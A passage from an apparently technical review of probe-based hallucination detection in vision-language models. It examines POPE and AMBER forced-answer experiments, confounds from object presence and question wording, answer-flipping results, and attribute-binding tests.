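The AMBER paper does not give totals for the two correct answers, but its results reveal them. Wang, Wang and colleagues report each model's accuracy *A* over all questions, and its precision *P* and recall *R* with "No" as the class to be found. Errors are either missed "No" questions, a share *s*(1 − *R*) of all questions, or wrong "No" answers, a share *sR*(1/*P* − 1). The two add up to 1 − *A*, so

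$$s = \frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, with an accuracy of 0.720, a precision of 0.932 and a recall of 0.624, this calculation gives 0.664 as the share of questions whose correct answer is "No". The result is also 0.66 or 0.67 for seven of the other eight models, and 0.64 for GPT-4V. The same calculation by question type gives 0.50 for attributes and, for most models, 0.41 for relations. These shares correspond to 3,814 attribute questions and about 690 relation questions with "No" as the correct answer. Adding the 4,924 existence questions brings the total to 66% of the 14,216 questions.

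A classifier using only the forced yes-or-no answer would score 0.66 on AMBER. The attention probe scores between 0.94 and 0.99 there, so the answer word cannot fully explain its performance. How much the word contributes is unknown, because the published controls do not cover AMBER.

Repeating the within-polarity control on AMBER would not be enough to show whether a probe detects hallucination. Among the forced "Yes" recordings, about 52% of the hallucinated ones belong to existence questions, and none of the faithful ones do. A probe that recognised only the wording of existence questions would therefore score 0.76. The control would have to run separately on each question type, excluding existence questions, which all have the same label under a fixed answer.

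### Object presence

Fixing the forced word rules out the answer word as an explanation for a probe's score, but it also makes the label depend only on whether the object is in the image. Each within-polarity probe in the table is therefore an object detector, trained on COCO's labels and applied to a VLM's internal activity. It could score 0.97 without detecting that the model has given a false answer.

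In the earlier notation, the hidden state has components *u* for the answer word, *v* for presence and *w* for their product, and *t* is +1 for a present object and −1 for an absent one. Fixing the word gives

$$h_{\text{Yes}} = u + t(v+w) + \text{noise}, \qquad h_{\text{No}} = -u + t(v-w) + \text{noise}$$

A within-polarity probe can use *v* or *w*, and a high score does not show which. A linear probe on "yes" and "no" answers together can use only *w*, because the label is the exclusive-or of answer word and object presence. The last column of the table is therefore stronger evidence that the recordings encode a mismatch between answer and image than the two columns before it. For four of the six models, the score in the last column is within 0.01 of the other two, so presence by itself seems to add little. It may add more for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4.

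There is a simple way to test this directly, which is to train a probe on the "Yes" recordings and test it on the "No" recordings. If the noise is equal in all directions, such a probe gives a "No" recording a score proportional to

$$-t\,(v+w)\cdot(v-w) = -t\,(|v|^2-|w|^2)$$

False "No" answers have *t* = +1, so the probe ranks them above true "No" answers if *w* is stronger than *v*, and below them if *v* is stronger. A probe that had learned only to detect absent objects would have an AUROC far below 0.5. Wang, Jin and colleagues trained and tested within the same polarity, so their control does not include this comparison.

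Even a probe that relied entirely on *w* could be described as an object detector whose output is compared with the answer word. The best reply is that the VLM must be doing the detecting. Attention shares measure how much each head attends to the image and to the text, not what the image contains, so a linear probe cannot recognise an oven from them. The probe also reached an AUROC of about 0.94 on LLaVA-1.5-7B with only 100 recordings, barely one for each of COCO's 80 categories. It must therefore be relying on a general signal from the VLM of whether the requested object is present.

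On this view, calling the probe an object detector is not a criticism. The probe shows that the model holds information about the object that a linear rule can use, which is interesting whenever the model's own answer doesn't reflect that information.

*CLOSE* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in captions. It compares hidden states with self-asking, in which the model answers a separate yes-or-no question about an object it has mentioned. Among LLaVA-1.5-7B's mentions with a similar probability of "yes", that probability separated hallucinated from real objects with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.77. Adding a linear score computed from the hidden state raised these to between 0.65 and 0.86, so the hidden states contained information about the objects that the model's answers did not. The score was trained with automatic signals instead of human labels, so it cannot simply have learned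 COCO's annotation habits.

What a VLM represents as presence may still depend on the scene as much as on the object. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, took POPE questions about present objects and edited the images. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 97% of the original questions. It still did so for 87% after they blacked out the object's pixels and for 71% after they blacked out the whole box around it. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, the rate was 63%, and across six models it ranged from 27% to 63%. (A black silhouette can still give away the object, so the replacement is the cleaner test.)

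Lan and colleagues tested answers rather than probes, but their edited images would work well with forced answers. Replacing the oven in a kitchen image makes "Yes" false and "No" true without changing the rest of the kitchen or the question. A probe's output should reverse if it responds to the oven, but not if it responds to what kitchens usually contain.

### Question text

A question can also reveal its own answer, as the toothbrush questions in POPE's popular split probably do. Paired forcing doesn't prevent this, because the clue comes from the object's name combined with the forced word. The within-polarity control doesn't prevent it either, because when the forced word is fixed, the object's name alone is a sufficient clue.

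The models' own answers depend on the image. When Lan and colleagues removed it, the accuracy of seven VLMs on 300 POPE questions fell from 94–98% to 50–57%. But this does not limit how accurate a trained probe could be without an image. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% whatever information it has about the objects, and it was not trained on POPE's labels, whereas the probe is trained on some of them.

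The right baseline would force the model to give both answers with no image and train a new probe on those recordings. A version that needs less compute would train a text classifier on the question and the forced word. Wang, Jin and colleagues include neither in their controls, and neither appears in the main text of Li, Geng and colleagues' paper. Blurring the images weakened the probe in Li, Geng and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the image matters, but a blurred photograph still shows what kind of scene it is.

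Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, took more care over wording in a related experiment. They studied "mirages", in which a VLM answers as if it had seen an image when its answer does not depend on one. They had a language model rephrase each question four times, and looked for pairs of versions where, for the same image, one led to a mirage and the other to a normal answer. They trained probes on these pairs and compared them with a naive Bayes classifier that used only the words of the responses. The classifier did consistently worse than probes that compared the two members of a pair.

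Images can also provide a shortcut. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, predicted the errors of eight VLMs on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. A probe that received only the averaged image features, without the question, had a mean AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.87 for a probe at the last token of the question. The image-only probe had presumably learned that some kinds of image, such as mathematical diagrams, come with harder questions. POPE's balance within each image rules out this shortcut, even when the forced word is fixed.

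#### AMBER's wording

AMBER looks more exposed because its attribute questions come in pairs, and the wording often suggests which of the two has the correct value. Among the 100 attribute questions in a preview on Hugging Face, "Is the sky sunny in this image?" appears five times and the answer is always "yes". The grass is green all three times the question comes up, and the incorrect alternatives are blue, black and white. In all 11 pairs about number, the incorrect number is the larger one. Twelve questions appear more than once, and only two of them, whether a man is sitting and whether he is standing, have answers that vary.

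A hundred questions are a small sample from the start of the list. Still, three of Wang, Jin and colleagues' results fit the idea that probes pick up such regularities:

- All six models answer AMBER questions less accurately than POPE questions, yet the attention probe scores higher on AMBER for every one of them. MiniGPT-4 gets 50.3% of AMBER questions right, and its probe has an AUROC of 0.94.
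- Token probability, which involves no training, has a lower AUROC on AMBER than on POPE for all six models.
- Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its average AUROC on AMBER from 97.4 to 98.3. On POPE and on both caption datasets, it made the results slightly worse. A hidden layer is useful for learning combinations such as "existence question, answered Yes".

AMBER also provides more training data than a POPE split does, and that could explain part of this pattern.

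#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a text model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

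A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but memorisation could account for much more of its accuracy. By this standard, the linear probe of Wang, Jin and colleagues is more informative than the three-layer network of Li, Geng and colleagues, though neither team measured selectivity.

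*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* argues that such a task is unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control task. The best possible model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. Selectivity therefore shows how much a probe could memorise, not how much of its score on the real task comes from memorising.

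A more recent paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)*, comes closer to answering that. It probes text models at different points in their step-by-step reasoning, where position alone partly predicts the label. One control shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. Probes using the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

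On POPE, the control would use the object's name in place of position. For each object, such as a toothbrush or an oven, the experimenter would shuffle the correct answers among all the questions about it and relabel both recordings in each pair to match. The labels would mark each object as present as often as before, but would no longer depend on the photographs. A probe trained and tested on these labels would show how much accuracy the object's name alone provides, and any additional accuracy from the real probe would have to come from the image.

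Another option is to remove the clue from the data. *Yin and Yang (2015)* pairs each yes-or-no question with two similar clip-art scenes, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". Forcing both answers on both scenes would give four recordings per question, balanced so that the question and the forced word could not predict the label, even together. For POPE, it would be enough to ask about each object equally often when it is present and when it is absent.

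### Flipping the model's answers

If a probe finds the model's real errors, it should be possible to correct them. Wang, Jin and colleagues let each model answer freely, applied the attention probe to that answer, and switched "Yes" to "No" or the reverse whenever the probe classified it as hallucinated. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | POPE before | POPE after | AMBER before | AMBER after |
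|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.4 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 91.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.5 | 90.3 | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 93.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 83.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 65.7 | 84.5 | 50.3 | 85.5 |

This is the only one of their yes-or-no experiments that uses the models' own answers, and the results are more informative than they look. A final answer is correct in two cases: the model was right and the probe left the answer alone, or the model was wrong and the probe flagged it. If the probe flags a share *r* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, then

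$$\text{accuracy after flipping} = A(1-f) + (1-A)\,r$$

The probe classifies the model's answer correctly in exactly these two cases, so accuracy after flipping equals the probe's accuracy at detecting errors in the model's own answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, that accuracy is 89.3%, while a detector that never flagged an answer would get 86.4%.

The gain of 2.9 points means the probe corrected more answers than it made wrong. If it caught half of the model's errors, for example, it would correct 6.8 answers per 100 and make 3.9 wrong, so 64% of its flags would be right. The published figures are not enough to determine *r* and *f* separately.

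On POPE's adversarial split, whose questions were designed to provoke hallucination, the net gain for the two LLaVA and two Qwen models was close to zero. The probe must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, so unless it flagged almost nothing, only about half of its flags were right. Yet its forced AUROC on that split is 0.94 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.96 for the Qwen models. A probe can therefore score high on forced pairs while doing little or nothing to improve on the model's answers.

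The gains on the other two splits need not come from hidden knowledge either. If the probe flags exactly one answer in each pair, the final answer is always the unflagged one, regardless of the model's original answer. Flipping then replaces the model's answer with that of a classifier trained on POPE's labels, and this classifier can be more accurate just because it has a better threshold for "yes".

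The counts that Jayakumar and Thilak published for LLaVA-1.5-7B allow a rough estimate of how much a better threshold would improve accuracy. On balanced questions with equal spreads of evidence, the highest accuracy any threshold can reach is Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With *d′* values of 2.72, 2.26 and 1.95, a better threshold would add about 3.0 points on the random split, 1.1 on the popular and 0.5 on the adversarial. The average gain is 1.5 points, about half of the gain from flipping, and it also nearly disappears on the adversarial questions. These figures are approximate because the spreads are not equal. A fair comparison would flip answers with a threshold learned from the logit gap and measure how much the probe adds. Wang, Jin and colleagues similarly attribute the gains of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP to recovery from a strong yes-bias.

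On AMBER, accuracy is even easier to raise on existence questions. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said "yes" to 28.5% of them, about 1,400 questions. Answering "No" to every existence question would have raised its overall accuracy from 72% to 82% without using the images. LLaVA-1.5-7B had fewer errors to correct in the flipping experiment, where it started from 83.5%, but such a rule might still produce its gain of 7.8 points. Results for each question type would show whether the gain arose this way.

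Flipping also doesn't show whether the attention pattern contributes to hallucination, since it changes the output after the model has answered. Wang, Jin and colleagues concede that they have not established cause and effect, which would take controlled interventions on individual heads. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the heads they scaled down as having "strong causal influence on hallucinations". But they chose those heads by the gradient of their probe's risk score, which measures how a head affects that score. The head's effect on the model's answer may be different.

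## Attributes: where forced choice is harder to interpret

An experimenter can force "Yes" and "No" for questions about attributes just as for questions about existence, but it is harder to tell what a probe has learned from the recordings. "Is there a lemon?" asks only whether a lemon is present. "Is the lemon green?", an example that Zhang, Xie and colleagues use, assumes there is a lemon and asks about its colour. To answer it, a model has to find the lemon, work out its colour and compare that with "green".

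### What a "No" denies

A "Yes" commits the model to a green lemon. A "No" fits a lemon of any other colour, so a model that mistakes a yellow lemon for an orange one still gets the answer right. On one reading, "No" also fits an image with no lemon at all. (Philosophers of language disagree about whether that answer is true or neither true nor false.)

If the question about the kitchen without a refrigerator is "Is the refrigerator black?", an experimenter who checks a list of the objects and their colours will find no black refrigerator and record "No" as correct. But "No" suggests that there is a refrigerator of some other colour, and a model that had imagined a white one would also say "No". The correct answer to "Is the refrigerator white?" is also "No", so a probe could classify all four forced answers correctly just by detecting that the refrigerator is missing.

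A few such questions can raise a score considerably. Suppose that a share *m* of the attribute questions name a missing object, and that the correct answers to the rest split evenly between "Yes" and "No". A detector that knows only which objects are missing can put "Yes" to those questions at the top of its ranking, "No" to them at the bottom, and everything else in a tie in the middle. Its AUROC is

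$$1 - \tfrac12(1-m)^2$$

With *m* at one-fifth, this is 0.68, without any information about colour.

AMBER avoids the problem by asking about attributes only of objects that are in the image, but the model may still overlook an object. If a small dog is lying down and the model misses it, the model may say "No" both when asked whether the dog is running, which is correct, and when asked whether it is lying down, which is wrong. An experimenter could first ask whether there is a dog, and keep the attribute questions only where the model says yes.

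### State, number and action in AMBER

Wang, Wang and colleagues put each correct and incorrect value into one of three templates:

| Type | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Is the (object) (state) in this image? | Is the sky sunny in this image? |
| Number | Is/Are there (number) (object) in this image? | Are there two men in this image? |
| Action | Does the (object) (action) in this image? | Does the woman laugh in this image? |

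They don't give the number of questions of each type, but the accuracies they report fit a mix of roughly 63% state, 26% number and 11% action.

Number questions don't presuppose the object as other attribute questions do, but they have a different ambiguity. A picture of three men also contains two men, so "Yes" is a defensible answer to "Are there two men?" Making the incorrect number larger than the true one solves this, since a picture of two men doesn't contain three. The AMBER questions previewed on Hugging Face follow this pattern, which keeps the labels unambiguous but lets a probe do well by treating small numbers as correct.

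LLaVA-1.5 did worst on state questions, answering 68.5% correctly, compared with 75.4% for number and 84.1% for action. Its precision and recall imply that it said "yes" to 93% of the state questions that gave the correct value and 56% of those that gave the wrong one. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports nearly the same F1 scores for the 7B model, at 57.7 for state, 69.9 for number and 81.1 for action. Because the model already makes so many real errors about states, researchers have less need to force false answers about them than about objects.

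### Detector results by question type

Neither of the two forced-answer experiments on AMBER gives a score for attributes alone. Wang, Jin and colleagues pool all the questions, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues report a single AMBER score for each detector and model.

A pooled score alone cannot show that a probe detects attribute hallucination. When one false and one true answer are drawn at random from AMBER, both are about attributes only 29% of the time. A probe that ranked those pairs no better than chance and all the others correctly would have an AUROC of 0.86. VIB-Probe's score for LLaVA-1.5-7B is 0.83, so if its sample has the same mix of questions as the full set, it could be ranking attribute answers no better than chance.

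Higher scores leave less room for this. The attention probe of Wang, Jin and colleagues has an overall AUROC of 0.981 with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Even if every wrongly ranked pair came from attribute questions, its AUROC on those questions would be about 0.93. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 0.83 for state questions. It gives no minimum for action questions, because they make up so few of the pairs that the probe could rank all of them backwards and still score 0.98 overall. With MiniGPT-4, the minimum for attribute questions is 0.79.

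So that probe can probably separate true from false forced answers about attributes, at least for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But much of its score could come from regularities in AMBER's wording, such as grass that is always green, and neither the pooled figure nor the minimum derived from it rules this out.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues did report results by type for DHCP, their detector based on attention to the image. These are for InstructBLIP-7B's own answers:

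| Question type | Answers | Wrong answers | Precision | Recall | Model's accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 987 | 133 | 95.5% | 94.7% | 86.5% | 98.7% |
| Attribute | 1,472 | 311 | 42.4% | 62.1% | 78.9% | 74.2% |
| Relation | 333 | 120 | 40.5% | 92.5% | 64.0% | 48.3% |

The correct answer to every existence question is "No", so flagging every "Yes" would give 100%. The detector's score is high but slightly below what this rule would achieve using only the answer.

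On attributes, 42% of the answers the detector flagged were wrong, twice the 21% expected from random flags. The attention patterns therefore carry some information about these errors, but not enough to correct them. Flipping the flagged answers would lower InstructBLIP's accuracy on attributes from 78.9% to 74.2%, because accuracy after flipping equals the detector's own accuracy. A stricter threshold might do better, since Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained the detector to favour catching errors over avoiding false alarms. Across all three question types, accuracy would stay at 79.8%, because the gain on existence questions offsets the losses on the other two.

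*HaloProbe* (2026) reports better results on attributes. Its detector combines token scores and attention to the image with other facts about the output. On AMBER, the detector also receives the model's own answer as an input and selects the final answer. With LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 88.1% on attributes and from 67.4% to 81.2% on relations.

If that gain is real, the detector found many of the model's errors. But a classifier trained on AMBER can also learn which answers its questions usually have. The figures before and after the correction may also not cover exactly the same questions. For attributes, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 56% of the questions belong to the class being scored before the correction, but 50% after it.

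### The red orange

Li, Geng and colleagues' probe, which uses only the final hidden state, did poorly at distinguishing "There is a red apple and a cute kitten" from the same sentence with "orange" in place of "apple".

Strictly, this is an object error, because the colour stays the same and the fruit changes. Li, Geng and colleagues also give it only as an example, with no error rate, so the frequency of such failures is unknown. The attribute version would be "a green apple", where the false word comes even earlier in the sentence.

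This is probably because the model uses the final hidden state to predict what comes next, and the kind of fruit hardly matters after "kitten". The state at the word "orange" might still reveal the error. *GLSim* (2025), which scores free captions without training a classifier, averages its scores over whole phrases such as "a red car". It outperformed its baselines on both attribute and relation errors in captions of 500 COCO images, labelled by GPT-4o. Averaging includes the false word in the score but reduces its effect, because the words around it may be faithful.

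A forced "Yes" seems to avoid the difficulty, because the question "Is the apple red?" contains the whole claim and "Yes" affirms all of it. Answering also requires the model to compare the apple's colour with "red", whereas reaching the end of a sentence about a kitten does not require such a comparison.

Forced choice only partly avoids this problem. If the image shows a red apple, a forced "Yes" is true after "Is the apple red?" and false after "Is the apple green?", but the two inputs differ in only one earlier word, just like the two kitten sentences. A probe at "Yes" can separate them only if the model has carried the result of comparing the question with the image forward to that position. The POPE results suggest that models do this for the presence of objects. For attributes, one could compare the distance between the two "Yes" states with the distance between the final states of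 "There is a red apple" and "There is a green apple" when each sentence goes on to mention a kitten.

Longer questions bring the original problem back. If the question is "Is there a red apple and a cute kitten?", a false "Yes" could be wrong about the colour, the fruit or the kitten, and the label doesn't show which.

The question may also change what the model represents. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that the prompt alters how strongly the image tokens express an object's shape and colour, depending on which of the two it asks about. In a model whose tokens draw only on earlier ones, the prompt can affect the image tokens only if it comes before the image. But tokens after the question can respond to it wherever the image is placed, so a probe that works after a colour question might fail on a caption in which the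 model mentions a colour unprompted.

### Matching properties to objects

In a kitchen with a white chair and a black oven, a model could detect both colours and still call the chair black. Matching each property to its object is called binding. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of assigning the right colour to each of three squares.

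Pham and Schott (2024) designed *H-POPE*, a test that includes this difficulty. It extends POPE to questions about colour, material and shape, using COCO images and an existing collection of attribute labels. For each image, they asked whether an object was present and then whether it had a given attribute. They chose wrong attributes in the same three ways that POPE chooses absent objects, and added a fourth, which takes them from other objects in the same image. For example, a question of the fourth kind might be whether a road sign is green when the trees behind it are.

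They tested the models' answers, with no internal probe. LLaVA got 65–72% of the attribute questions right, compared with 75–85% of the object questions. Pham and Schott conclude that all three of their models did worst when the wrong attribute came from another object in the image, but their overall accuracies support this only for InstructBLIP. The rates at which the models wrongly accepted an attribute, calculated from the published precision and recall, show the same thing:

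| Source of the wrong attribute | mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38% | 34% | 14% |
| Most frequent | 21% | 19% | 12% |
| Often occurs with the correct ones | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| Another object in the image | 36% | 33% | 25% |

InstructBLIP was much more likely to accept an attribute that belonged to another object in the picture than one chosen at random. The other two models were not, so their errors may not come from binding attributes to the wrong objects.

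The models also leaned towards "yes" on objects, but mostly towards "no" on attributes. LLaVA said "yes" to between 41% and 51% of H-POPE's attribute questions, while LLaVA-1.5's results on AMBER imply that it said "yes" to about 75% of state questions. Pham and Schott appear to have used LLaVA-1.5 for H-POPE too, since they cite the paper that introduced it. A model's real attribute errors can therefore be mainly false acceptances on one test and mainly false denials on another, whereas paired forcing always produces both in fixed proportions.

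Overlapping labels also make forced answers harder to interpret. In one H-POPE example, the annotations describe a fence as both iron and metal. When asked whether the fence was iron, the model answered "No" and added that it was metal. This counts as an error, but the explanation makes the answer reasonable, and a forced yes-or-no answer would leave that explanation out.

Studies of image encoders suggest that binding is especially hard to recover with linear probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe recovered nine geometric properties of a single drawn face with correlations of at least 0.98. When the image contained two faces, linear probes explained less than about 45% of the variation in each property. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) used probes to predict which features belonged together from an encoder's summary of the whole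 image. Linear probes did worst, while quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of numbers, did nearly as well as a neural network with three million weights.

These results mean a linear probe that works on single objects may not work on scenes with several objects. A VLM's answer token could still carry a linear signal, because the language model has many more layers in which to combine the information.

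A suitable test could build on *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), which collected 11,251 pairs of questions about real photographs. The two questions in each pair ask for the colours of different objects of the same kind in the same photograph, such as the car on the left and the car on the right.

Suppose one car is red and the other blue, and turn the questions into yes-or-no form. Let *o* be +1 if the question is about the left car and −1 if it is about the right one, *k* be +1 for "red" and −1 for "blue", and *g* be +1 if the red car is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. With *a* as the forced word, +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", the answer is true exactly when

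$$a \cdot o \cdot k \cdot g = +1$$

A mirrored copy of each photograph would supply the opposite arrangement of the cars. If every combination of forced word, object, colour and image layout were equally common, a detector that lacked any one of these four facts would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Detecting something red in the picture would not help, nor would a bias towards certain colours. A linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined all four facts.

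## Probes on the answers models choose themselves

When the model chooses its own answers and the experimenter labels the mistakes, each question gives one recording instead of two, and most recordings are faithful. A probe can then also predict mistakes from whatever makes a question hard for the model. Forcing both answers to every question prevents the probe from using that difficulty as a clue.

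### Attention patterns behind wrong answers

Zhang, Xie and colleagues designed DHCP for this setting, although later papers also ran it on forced answers. It records the attention weight from each generated token to each image token, in every head of every layer, and averages over the generated tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B that makes 576 × 32 × 32 = 589,824 numbers per answer, so DHCP keeps track of where in the image the attention falls. A two-layer network with 128 hidden units then classifies the answer as hallucinated or not. (InstructBLIP has only 32 image tokens, and for that model they ran two such networks in sequence and flagged an answer only if both agreed.)

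POPE's 500 images yield too few errors to train a network of this size. Zhang, Xie and colleagues therefore applied POPE's recipe to 22,670 COCO images, which gave 326,448 training questions and 81,612 test questions on separate images. They corrected for the rarity of errors by sampling each class in inverse proportion to its size.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 10,198 of the test questions wrong. The detector caught 87.7% of these errors and wrongly flagged about 1,380 of the 71,414 correct answers, so its precision was 86.7%. The table gives the results for all four models, along with a transfer test on POPE-style questions about images from GQA:

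| Model | COCO precision | COCO recall | GQA precision | GQA recall | Model's accuracy on GQA | Detector's accuracy on GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.7% | 87.7% | 41.9% | 64.9% | 89.4% | 86.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.5% | 85.9% | 36.4% | 56.1% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 66.6% | 89.0% | 34.3% | 73.3% | 90.4% | 83.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 64.1% | 78.4% | 33.4% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 76.7% |

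Precision on GQA is still about 2.6 to 4 times what random flags would achieve, so part of the signal carries over. But in all four cases, accuracy on GQA after flipping the flagged answers, which equals the detector's accuracy, is lower than the model's own accuracy. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because a segmentation program rather than human annotators identified the objects in the GQA images.

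More varied training data helps a little. On questions about ImageNet photographs, the Qwen detector had a precision of 45.4% and a recall of 63.5% after training on COCO alone. Adding GQA and a third image collection raised precision to 52.0% and recall to 65.8%. Flipping the answers it flagged would then raise Qwen's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.3%.

#### What the detector may have learned from COCO

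The gains on COCO itself are much larger. Flipping the flagged answers on the original POPE questions raised Qwen's average accuracy over the three splits from 86.6% to 96.8%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 87.0% to 96.1%. Three details suggest that not all of the improvement came from finding real errors.

Before the correction, about 87% of Qwen's errors were wrong "No" answers. It said "No" to 23.2% of the questions about present objects but "Yes" to only 0.9–6.3% of those about absent ones. Because "No" made up only 56% of its correct answers, a detector that scored every "No" as more likely to be wrong than every "Yes" would have an AUROC of about 0.66 on Qwen's own answers. Paired forcing on POPE removes this shortcut, but a test on a model's own answers needs a separate check for it.

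Some of those denials were probably right. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "Yes" labels were wrong, or about 140 of the 1,500 questions about supposedly present objects. After flipping, only 52 of Qwen's answers to these questions were "No", so at least 87 of the mislabelled questions ended up with a "Yes" that matched COCO's label but contradicted the picture. The detector had trained on other COCO images labelled in the same way, so it could have learned to reproduce the same errors.

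Oddly, flipping raised Qwen's accuracy on absent objects from 96.5% to 99.0% on the popular split but lowered it from 99.1% to 96.5% on the random split, which should be easier. The detector may have learned to recognise the common objects that the popular split asks about, if the attention pattern contains enough information about the question.

To study the causes of hallucination, Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which POPE split an error came from. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the largest class. They suggest that errors with different causes have different attention patterns. But here too, the patterns could differ because the splits ask about different objects, even if the errors have the same cause.

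#### False alarms and uncertainty

Zhang, Xie and colleagues argue that DHCP is better than its precision suggests, because many false alarms are answers the model was unsure of. They measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It averaged 0.487 for 2,169 correct answers that DHCP flagged as hallucinations, and 0.792 for 21,128 that it did not flag. If the two probabilities add up to one, the chosen answer had an average probability of about 0.74 in the first group and 0.90 in the second. They don't say which model these figures come from, but the counts fit InstructBLIP but not Qwen, because the detector for Qwen raised fewer than 2,169 false alarms on the whole test set.

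A lucky guess deserves a warning, and a guess on a yes-or-no question can easily be right. But the finding also means that the detector's output overlaps with a quantity that can be read from the model's output without training a detector. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answers, the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits alone has an AUROC of roughly 0.77. Testing DHCP against that gap on the same answers would show how much the attention pattern adds.

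### Predicting an error before the answer

DHCP needs at least one generated token, but Kogilathota and colleagues tried to predict errors before the model writes anything. They recorded the averaged output of the image encoder, the hidden state at the last image token and the hidden state at the last token of the question. They recorded each hidden state at five depths and trained a separate small network on each recording. GPT-4 labeled the models' answers by comparing them with the reference answers, and it agreed with a consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.

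These are the AUROCs, with hidden states from the final layer. The last two columns refer to the probe at the question token, at the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall:

| Model | Image encoder | Last image token | Last question token | Errors caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 71% | 57% |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 80% | 54% |
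| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 57% | 49% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 69% | 54% |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 67% | 51% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 69% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 62% | 52% |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 25% | 15% |

For seven of the eight models, probes clearly work best at the question token. FastVLM is the exception, which remains unexplained. Because the image tokens come before the question, the first two recordings contain no information about the question. At the question token in LLaVA-Next, AUROC rises from 0.50 at the first depth to 0.85 a quarter of the way up the model and 0.90 halfway.

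Even with an AUROC above 0.9, about half of the warnings are false alarms, because errors are rare. The precision figures may be slightly too high, since Kogilathota and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to calculate precision.

Part of the AUROC comes from mixing easy and hard subject areas. The average error rate ranges from about 6% to 47% across the eight areas in the test, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting the area. Within the two largest areas, attribute recognition and visual understanding, the average AUROC at the question token is still 0.86, so the probe is detecting more than the area there. The average is 0.69 on questions about identity and general knowledge. On video sequences, where the models did worst, it is 0.46, which is no better than guessing.

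#### Why this works only for own answers

On forced pairs, all of these probes would score exactly 0.5, because they read a state that both candidates share. When the model chooses its own answer, there is only one answer per question. The model gets hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so a score for difficulty tends to rank errors above correct answers. Under greedy decoding, the last state before the answer also determines the answer, so for a one-word reply it already contains everything needed to work out both the answer and any sign that it is wrong. Reading the state after the answer might make that information easier for a linear probe to use, but it does not add any.

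The model's state before it answers can help a probe judge a particular candidate if the probe is trained for that candidate. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) trains two kinds of probe on the last token of the prompt. One predicts whether the model's overall decision will be right, and the other uses a separate classifier for each candidate to predict whether it belongs in the correct solution. A similar pair of classifiers, one for "Yes" and one for "No", could rank forced answers from the question token alone. They would amount to a single object detector with its output reversed for one of the two words.

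### Entropy and conflict at the final answer

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, asked models to describe the evidence in the image before giving a final "Yes" or "No". They then took three measurements from the output probabilities, without using hidden states. One is the average uncertainty while the model writes its evidence, based on how it divides probability between factual words and words that express doubt. Another is the entropy of the final choice between "Yes" and "No". The third, which they call inferential conflict, compares the probability of the final answer *a* with and without the image *I*, keeping the written evidence *T* the same:

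$$S = \log p(a \mid I, T) - \log p(a \mid T)$$

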